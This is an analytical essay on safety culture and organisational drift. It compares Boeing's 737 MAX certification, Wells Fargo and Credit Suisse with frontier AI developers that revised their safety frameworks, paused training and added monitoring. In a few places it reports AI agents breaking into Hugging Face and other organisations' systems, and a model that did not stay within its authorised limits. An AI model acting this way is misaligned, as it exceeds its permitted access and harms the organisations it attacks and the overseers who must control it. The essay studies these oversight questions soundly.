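The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it calls authorised representatives. They must put the FAA's interests first when they do this work, but Boeing pays them. They are like a risk officer who answers to the manager of a bank branch, except that the regulator also relies on them for information.

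In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS at a meeting that no senior managers attended. They recorded in the minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep using the name. The House committee accepted that the Speed Trim description was technically accurate and that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes describing it as new.

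At least four representatives also knew about the test pilot's slow reaction. They were not required to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. The committee acknowledged that not every such failure to report broke the FAA's rules, so a representative could follow the rules and still leave the regulator without a fact it needed.

A whistleblower gave the committee the results of an internal survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. More than 520 people in the delegated certification programme took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

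The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how often pressure changed a certification decision. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised another result, that 97% of employees knew how to report undue pressure. But an employee who knows the procedure may stay silent if she expects to be punished for using it.

Warnings could also get lost inside the FAA, where separate offices each had part of the information about MCAS. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them.

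### Warnings that did reach the top

Some warnings reached people with the authority to act. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme. He wrote that staff were exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass procedures and that Boeing should pause production. The programme head replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but a meeting took more than five weeks to arrange. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such circumstances, the programme head answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

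Production continued to speed up. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, and a company lawyer contacted him. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board and received no reply. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash, so acting on Pierson's letters might not have prevented the second. But structural secrecy did not keep his warning from Boeing's leaders.

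Boeing also knew about a fault in a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 it told its supplier that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, a problem its own tests had missed two years earlier. It planned to fix the software in 2020, and it drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but Boeing was supposed to make it work because it was part of the approved design.

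After that crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA repeatedly said that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft, which again put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to ground them.

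### What had changed by 2024 and 2025

After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who certify on the FAA's behalf, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide temporary layoffs. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without suffering for it.

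A month earlier, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

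The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and faulted the FAA for not making Boeing deal with repeated breaches of the same procedure. By 2024 Boeing had given its certifying employees somewhat more independence, but five years after Pierson's email the factory still could not reliably track its own work.

### Drift or deliberate calculation?

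The alternative explanation to drift is what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers know about a danger, weigh its cost against the profit and go ahead. The difference matters because larger penalties can deter a manager who calculates the risk but have little effect on one who believes there is no danger.

Among the companies discussed so far, Meta comes closest to calculation, if the documents about its expected fines are accurate. Credit Suisse comes closer to drift, because its staff tolerated a breach of the limit for months and eventually raised the limit, much as NASA adjusted its standard to the damage it kept finding.

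The strongest evidence for drift at NASA is that engineers and managers openly recorded the O-ring damage for years and kept approving flights. People who thought they were risking astronauts' lives would have had reason to hide the damage. The warning on the night before the launch favours the rival view that managers knowingly took the risk, since they heard a clear objection while under pressure to keep to the schedule. But years of accepted damage explain why they might have sincerely disbelieved the warning. A weakness of Vaughan's account is that it relies on documents, which show only what people were willing to write down.

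The evidence on Boeing is more mixed. Teal's ignorance and the mistaken reply about faulty sensors fit the drift explanation, since people cannot weigh a danger they do not understand. The 2013 minutes fit calculation, because they openly list certification and training as reasons to play down MCAS. So does the chief technical pilot's December 2017 message that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud. The House committee could not say whether Boeing's removal of MCAS from the manuals was intentional deception or poor judgement.

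These documents show Boeing employees deliberately limiting what outsiders learned about MCAS, but not that they expected anyone to die. The timing suggests how calculation and drift may have combined. In 2013, Boeing's staff decided how to describe MCAS, which was then a minor system meant only for rare situations, as Barkett and colleagues note. Three years later the redesign made it much more powerful, but Boeing did not reconsider what pilots needed to know.

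## How much do root-cause reports prove, and do their lessons carry over?

Most of what the public knows about the failures at Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse and Boeing comes from investigations that began after the damage was done. The investigators knew how events had turned out, they studied only organisations where something had gone wrong, and some worked for the organisation they were investigating. These limitations can make their explanations look stronger than they are.

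### Knowing how events turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The classic test dates from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students did not learn who won. The others read one more sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

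Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four stories. In every one, learning an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

It also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this detail 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

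In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high, so an investigator probably cannot remove the bias just by trying to be fair. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failures.

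A dated memo shows that someone gave a warning, but hindsight can make that warning look more important than it did at the time. Kroll and colleagues write that the hazards behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand". Suppose a project's engineers raise 500 concerns that seem equally serious, and one turns out to be fatal. An investigator will find a clear and genuine warning, but a manager who stopped work for every such concern would have stopped 500 times. Readers need to know about the other 499 concerns to judge the manager fairly.

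The most reliable evidence is therefore a judgment recorded before the outcome. The FAA estimated how many 737 MAX aircraft might crash before the second crash happened, and Credit Suisse's weekly reports compared Archegos with a limit the bank itself had set.

### Companies that nobody investigated

Inquiries also start from failures, so they don't examine banks that had hard sales goals but opened no false accounts. The invented figures below show why this matters. Each case has 1,000 banks, and investigators report on every one that fails.

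| | If hard goals make no difference | If hard goals triple the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with hard goals | 900, of which 9 fail (1%) | 500, of which 15 fail (3%) |
| Banks without them | 100, of which 1 fails (1%) | 500, of which 5 fail (1%) |
| Reports that find hard goals | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

If many banks set hard goals, investigators will often find them at failed banks even when the goals are harmless. To tell whether the goals contributed to the failures, investigators must also look at banks that did not fail.

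Barkett and colleagues, who apply the lessons of past disasters to AI, acknowledge this limit. They chose their cases for their unusually full records, and say the cases show how organisations drift but "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common and disasters are rare, finding drift in a company is weak evidence that it will have a disaster.

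The studies of loan officers and of large American banks' risk functions avoid this problem because their subjects were not chosen for having failed.

### A board that investigated itself

The four directors who ran the Wells Fargo inquiry included the board's chair, its vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee, according to a briefing paper for the California State Assembly. The board's chair, Stephen Sanger, had been a director since 2003. He said the board had taken "the appropriate action with the information that it was given", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The directors' seats were also at risk. A week before they published their findings, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote recommended opposing 12 of the bank's 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million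 More From Ex-Executives*.

Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely ignored their own role. In 2004 the investment firm Northstar Asset Management had asked the board to review executive pay over concerns about abusive loan sales. The board refused, saying its pay policies already encouraged appropriate selling. Bloxham, who advises boards for a living, added that the directors had not examined in depth whether the bank retaliated against whistleblowers, and had given up none of their own pay.

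The complaint is partly justified. Two of the three faults the directors admitted date from 2014 or later, although the audit committee had been receiving material on sales misconduct since at least 2002.

Lawyers for Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank, rejected the findings and said that a "full and fair examination of the facts" would produce a different conclusion. She had refused an interview on her lawyers' advice, so the directors had to infer her motives from emails and from colleagues, some of whom had reason to blame her.

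### What the regulator alleged

The OCC could compel witnesses to appear. In January 2020 it charged Tolstedt and four former colleagues, setting out its allegations in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*. It sought $25 million from Tolstedt, so the second examination did not favour her. She and her risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. The former general counsel and two former senior auditors testified that the misconduct was systemic and rooted in the division's business model.

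The regulator and the directors thus agreed that unreachable goals and pressure to meet them were the root cause. They differed on other points:

- **Dismissals for missing goals.** The directors did not establish how many there were. The OCC counted about 8,520 dismissals for poor sales performance between 2011 and September 2016, well above the 5,300 or so for sales misconduct over a similar period. Employees who said they had feared for their jobs therefore had good reason.
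- **Weak detection.** The directors described steps that were too slow and too small. The OCC alleged that the bank had designed its controls to miss most misconduct. From July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, and the bank's monitoring team referred an average of three for investigation.
- **Motive.** The directors thought that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had probably withheld information so that they could deal with the problem in their own way. The OCC alleged that senior executives ignored misconduct to protect a division that earned 55–60% of the company's profits.
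- **Lawyers and auditors.** The directors cut the pay of the heads of law and audit as part of a collective penalty. The OCC charged both men individually.

The board's inquiry seems to have identified the cause correctly but judged the bank's leaders more leniently than the OCC did. But the OCC is not a fully independent check. It quotes the directors' findings on several points, including that the goals were unattainable. It had also supervised the bank during the years in question, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation in which executives hid the problem. Hindsight may also have influenced some of the testimony. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, agreed that the problem was systemic after learning new things "here the last few days".

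The penalties are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. According to the OCC (2025), an administrative judge held a 38-day hearing. RegReport's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator over phony sales* (2025) describes how the agency raised its proposed penalties in January 2025, from $2 million to $7 million for one auditor and from $500,000 to $1.5 million for the other. Three months later it settled with both men for less than 2% of the new total, according to American Banker. The hearing had ended years earlier, so new evidence from it cannot explain the change. Eight other former executives, including Tolstedt, had already settled for a total of about $43 million.

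### Comparisons within a single company

Investigators can partly answer the objection about selection by comparing periods or regions within a company. At Wells Fargo, the share of new accounts that customers funded fell as sales goals rose, and recovered after the bank eased them. The later fall in dismissals is weaker evidence, especially if the OCC is right that the Community Bank paused active monitoring until about July 2014 to limit dismissals.

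Regional differences provide another test. The Independent Directors of Wells Fargo followed one manager, Shelley Freeman, whom witnesses described as an aggressive seller. She ran the Los Angeles region until 2009. Its funding rate was below the Community Bank's overall rate throughout that time and consistently above it after she left. The bank sent her to Florida, where the rate had dropped to about 71% by September 2012, compared with 77% overall. To check whether simulated funding explained the improvement in Los Angeles, the directors' data firm, FTI Consulting, removed the suspect accounts, and the pattern remained.

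This is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, but it has gaps. Freeman moved to Florida after Wells Fargo merged with another bank, Wachovia, and the merger may have affected the accounts there. Los Angeles also became the centre of simulated funding under her successor, even though its funding rate was above average. Internal investigators found in 2004 that gaming cases were "geographically consistent" across the company. Regional managers can explain why some places were worse than others, but the problem was widespread, which suggests a shared cause such as the sales goals.

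The documents on Meta contain a similar comparison. Prohibited advertising from China fell while a special team worked on the problem and rose again after Meta disbanded the team.

Comparisons like these support a causal claim about one company. Whether the same cause would operate in a different industry is a separate question.

### The case for applying the lessons to AI

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that it would. Besides Challenger and the 737 MAX, they studied Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Its operators had grown used to handling small faults informally. When a valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

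They draw four mechanisms from the research on such failures and match each to AI development:

- **Production pressure.** A handful of developers compete to be first, and the United States and China are rivals too. People who urge caution have to overcome those who want speed.
- **False assurance from past success.** When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, developers treat this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound.
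- **Structural secrecy.** Safety staff, product staff and leaders work in separate parts of the company with different incentives, so concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write their own safety policies, carry out many of the tests and enforce the results, much as Boeing's employees certified its aircraft.

In their view, each older case mainly illustrates one mechanism, while AI developers, none much more than ten years old, face all four together. They add that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens within the procedures.

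The match is plausible, but the categories are broad. Most large companies have deadlines, past successes and separate departments, so finding these at an AI developer does not distinguish it from the many firms that never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also argue that lessons from older disasters apply to AI, but they rely on some of the same cases, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. They warn that an accident may have no single root cause and can happen when every part works as intended, which is a reason not to expect one remedy to work everywhere.

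Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and developers have rewritten their policies, which is consistent with drift but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI developers also discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help unless the organisation changes, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

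### A test of learning against drift

They propose a partial test. A company that is learning would change its safety rules in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting would change them in response to competitors' moves. Researchers would classify each change between versions of each developer's safety policy as stricter or looser, then compare the changes with a timeline of product launches and safety incidents. Signs of drift would include increasingly permissive wording and clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does. Researchers could also add former employees' accounts to the timeline.

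The Archegos case suggests that the test can work. Credit Suisse doubled its limit on the client's simulated losses even though it had lowered the client's credit rating. That is hard to describe as learning, because the bank loosened the limit as the evidence about the client got worse.

Timing is harder to interpret in a fast-moving industry. If rivals launch 12 important models a year at random times, a policy change has an 86% chance of coming within 60 days after a launch by coincidence. Researchers would need to show that changes follow launches more often than this. They would also need to look at the content of each change, because a company may sensibly relax a rule after learning it was too strict. Companies write their own explanations and have an incentive to mention safety before competition. The test would also miss erosion that doesn't change the written rules, such as TD Bank's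 flat budget.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from a bank or an aircraft maker is more likely to apply elsewhere if the new setting shares the conditions under which the cause led to failure. The evidence on targets suggests looking first for a commercial goal that the company measures precisely, such as a sales quota. A launch date can have the same effect, as it did at NASA.

For the lessons to carry over, safety should also be hard to measure, or at least go unmeasured. At Wells Fargo, the head of internal investigations testified that a boss would almost certainly know when an employee missed a goal, but that the employee had very little chance of being caught opening an unauthorised account. Credit Suisse is a partial exception, since it measured the danger every week and still did not act.

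That failure had more to do with another condition, the control staff's dependence on the people they check. Outsiders can examine this fairly easily when a company publishes its reporting lines. Independence is not enough either, as the case of Wells Fargo's auditors shows.

The final condition is that the harm appears late, after the people who made the saving have been credited for it. None of the experiments on targets varied this delay, so the evidence comes mostly from the cases. The condition may hold for some AI risks and not others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and the company published a report on it in August, soon enough for the same managers to face the consequences. But a flaw that the tests do not detect could persist through several generations of models.

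## Has commercial pressure changed the safety rules of frontier AI developers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is growing fast but is probably still under commercial pressure because of its spending commitments. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). It has also committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

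Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months, which it can cover with the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September. It can meet the rest only if revenue keeps growing, which depends on customers preferring its models to its rivals'. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, more than half its revenue for the period, according to figures in International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*.

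Investors also expect growth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion in an offering that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. SpaceX had listed in June, four months after merging with the AI developer xAI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June but later postponed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that going public now would be ill-advised, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

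OpenAI faces similar expectations although it is not publicly listed. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) describes pressure on the company to show it can generate enough cash to justify that valuation. Anthropic overtook it in May with a valuation of $965 billion. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had regained momentum in sales by the autumn.

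### A race instead of a quota

Wells Fargo managers set branch bankers' sales targets and could have lowered them. A frontier developer usually aims to launch before its rivals or to have the most capable model, and its managers can't lower that target because it depends on what the rivals do. Boeing was in a similar position in 2011, when competition from a new Airbus led it within months to abandon its plan for a new aircraft.

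The two kinds of goal also create different temptations. A banker could invent an account. A developer cannot invent a working model, but it can launch one after less testing, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of neglect, because launch dates are public but few people can judge how thorough the tests were.

The same tests also take up more of a developer's time in the lead when new models appear more often. Suppose a model needs eight weeks of testing and a rival will overtake it 52 weeks after it is ready. Testing then takes up 15% of the developer's time in the lead. If the rival will overtake it after 12 weeks, testing takes up 67%. David Robinson, who helped to lead OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026, says the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI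 founders cheer Trump's calls*.

AI developers write most of their own safety rules, so they can change them under commercial pressure, whereas Wells Fargo's bankers had to break the bank's rules to reach an impossible goal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Developers publish these rules in their safety frameworks. The main revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic since the spring of 2025 are:

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | What preceded it |
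|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky model; it stops treating mass manipulation as a critical risk; it promises reports on its safeguards | Looser, but stricter on reporting | Sharper focus on the most important risks | Press reports of shorter safety reviews |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | Looser | A "minor revision" | Preparations to release Claude Opus 4 |
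| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards; it adds risk reports and outside review | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Competition, weak regulation, and a wish for more transparency | Release of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for regulators that covers manipulation and loss of control | Stricter | Legal obligations | Approaching deadlines in US and EU law |
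| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs and starts to rewrite its framework | Stricter on monitoring; rewrite unfinished | Growing risk from more capable models | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing the most important risks. But Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Comparing frameworks would not reveal this, because a company can shorten its reviews without breaking any written rule.

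A reasonable argument for the clause on rivals is that once a competitor has released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model probably adds less danger than the first. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But a rule like this lets careless developers lower the standard for careful ones. If five companies each promised only to be safer than the worst of the others, four of them could weaken their safeguards whenever the fifth did.

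OpenAI added manipulation back to its formal rules 13 months later. Its framework for regulators has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal obligations, it probably added manipulation back more because of lawmakers than because it had changed its view of the danger.

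Anthropic's May 2025 revision drew less attention. The security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's published version history, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic may have concluded that no company could yet stop such people, but it narrowed the requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

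### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

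Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has this pledge. It provides instead for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

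Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for changing its rule, which is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. At Credit Suisse, investigators had to work out from emails why risk staff gave way.

Kaplan's point has some force, because if one company stops and less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer, and the company that stopped loses customers and influence over how others behave. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds that there was real pressure under the old policy, though he does not believe it led the company to make unreasonable judgments. A strict rule can itself create such pressure. Staff have a strong reason to find that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would halt the company's main work. Similarly, risk staff at Credit Suisse agreed to a milder stress test after Archegos had far exceeded its limit on the original one.

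The blogger TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises.

In July 2024, 19 months before Anthropic changed its policy, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic. They reasoned that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Their prediction is more valuable than most later criticism because hindsight cannot have influenced it, but it was only partly right. Anthropic replaced the policy rather than abandoning it, and in its public explanations it mentioned rivals and regulation, not demands from investors.

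The revision weakened the authority of Anthropic's safety staff to halt training, though their findings may reach more people. Under the old policy, a safety officer who found the safeguards inadequate could cite a rule that required a pause. Under the new one, she can describe the problem in a risk report that outsiders may review, but she has to persuade someone to stop training.

### The review of July 2026

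AI companies have quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a US public radio interview with a technology journalist broadcast on 7 July 2026. The interview attributes this claim to a third-party review, the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

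The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents and news reports. It also sent them a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some graded only the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades.

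Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also had the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

News coverage focused on the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. According to the review, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier commitment. The grades do not measure these changes, because they describe each company's practices at a single point in time. The finding is expert opinion drawn from the reviewers' written comments, some of which the institute attributes to a single reviewer. The institute did not count how many rules had become stricter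 or looser.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt. A list of broken pledges is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out companies such as DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no safety framework and so no published pledge to weaken.

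An earlier study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed method. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. The study also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

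The two reviews are not fully independent, because the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which produced the earlier study. The overlap matters less for the pause pledges than for the grades, because anyone can check the pledges by comparing Anthropic's old policy with its new one.

### Pauses and withheld releases

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but Anthropic and OpenAI both then stopped work that their competitors could continue.

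OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The pause covered two weeks of training on models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, along with many projects involving cybersecurity or its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*.

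A less visible measure may delay OpenAI more than the August pause, which took two weeks. The company now requires monitoring of its most capable training runs at the level of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. This takes roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same computers, a run that used to take ten weeks would take about twelve, and the delay would recur with every run of that length.

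OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press reported that the company had stopped training its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

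Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Halting an external evaluation also has a safety drawback, because it delays what outsiders can learn about a model. But these evaluations had become dangerous, because Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

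Developers also promised future restraint. In an essay in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. When Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

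The listing-day promise partly overlaps with the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it is much harder to check because it depends on how confident Anthropic's leaders feel. The old policy tied a pause to specified safeguards at specified levels of capability.

Other calls for restraint depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026. Each made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms.

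### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues' test is whether a developer changes its safety rules because of new safety information or because of its competitors. By that standard, OpenAI's August measures look like learning. They followed a serious incident and a worrying assessment of a new model, and they made training slower and more expensive.

Anthropic's February revision looks more like drift, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. OpenAI's clause on rivals is also one of the signs that Barkett and colleagues tell researchers to look for. But the word "drift" doesn't fit either change well. At NASA, people gradually stopped seeing O-ring damage as a warning, whereas Anthropic still describes the danger as severe, and it announced and publicly defended the loosening of its rule. That is closer to an open decision to accept more risk, although much of the risk falls on people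 who had no part in the decision.

The dates of launches and policy revisions are weak evidence of whether commercial pressure caused the revisions, because both are so frequent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, 134 days after version 3.0.

Developers have loosened the rules that could have made them stop while a competitor carried on, and tightened rules on monitoring and disclosure, which take money and some time but let them keep competing. Google DeepMind also fits this pattern. Its updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but no longer has an effective commitment to pause. Competitive pressure would produce this pattern, but so would an honest conclusion that one developer stopping on its own achieves nothing. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the companies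 that hold this belief also profit from it.

The pauses of 2026 show that AI developers sometimes hold back work despite commercial pressure, but these pauses were easier to make than the one Anthropic had originally promised. The Hugging Face attack was public, so carrying on as before would have risked lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work at around the same time, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone.

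If the report is accurate, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, while its competitor Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But the commercial and safety motives overlap, since businesses may not want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions.

A harder case would be one where a developer's internal tests suggest a danger that customers would never notice and nobody outside the company knows about, just as a rival is about to launch. No developer is publicly confirmed to have had to decide whether to launch in those circumstances. If one has already launched a model in such a case, outsiders would probably learn of it only from its staff.

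## Have safety teams at frontier AI developers lost authority or information?

A control function needs resources, authority, information and independence from the people it checks. Evidence about all four has emerged from AI developers since 2024, mostly from OpenAI, and its strength varies. OpenAI has admitted that warnings did not reach the right people before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Journalists have reported shortages and team closures, sometimes citing unnamed sources. California has made allegations that no court has tested. OpenAI disputes claims about why it dismissed three of its safety staff.

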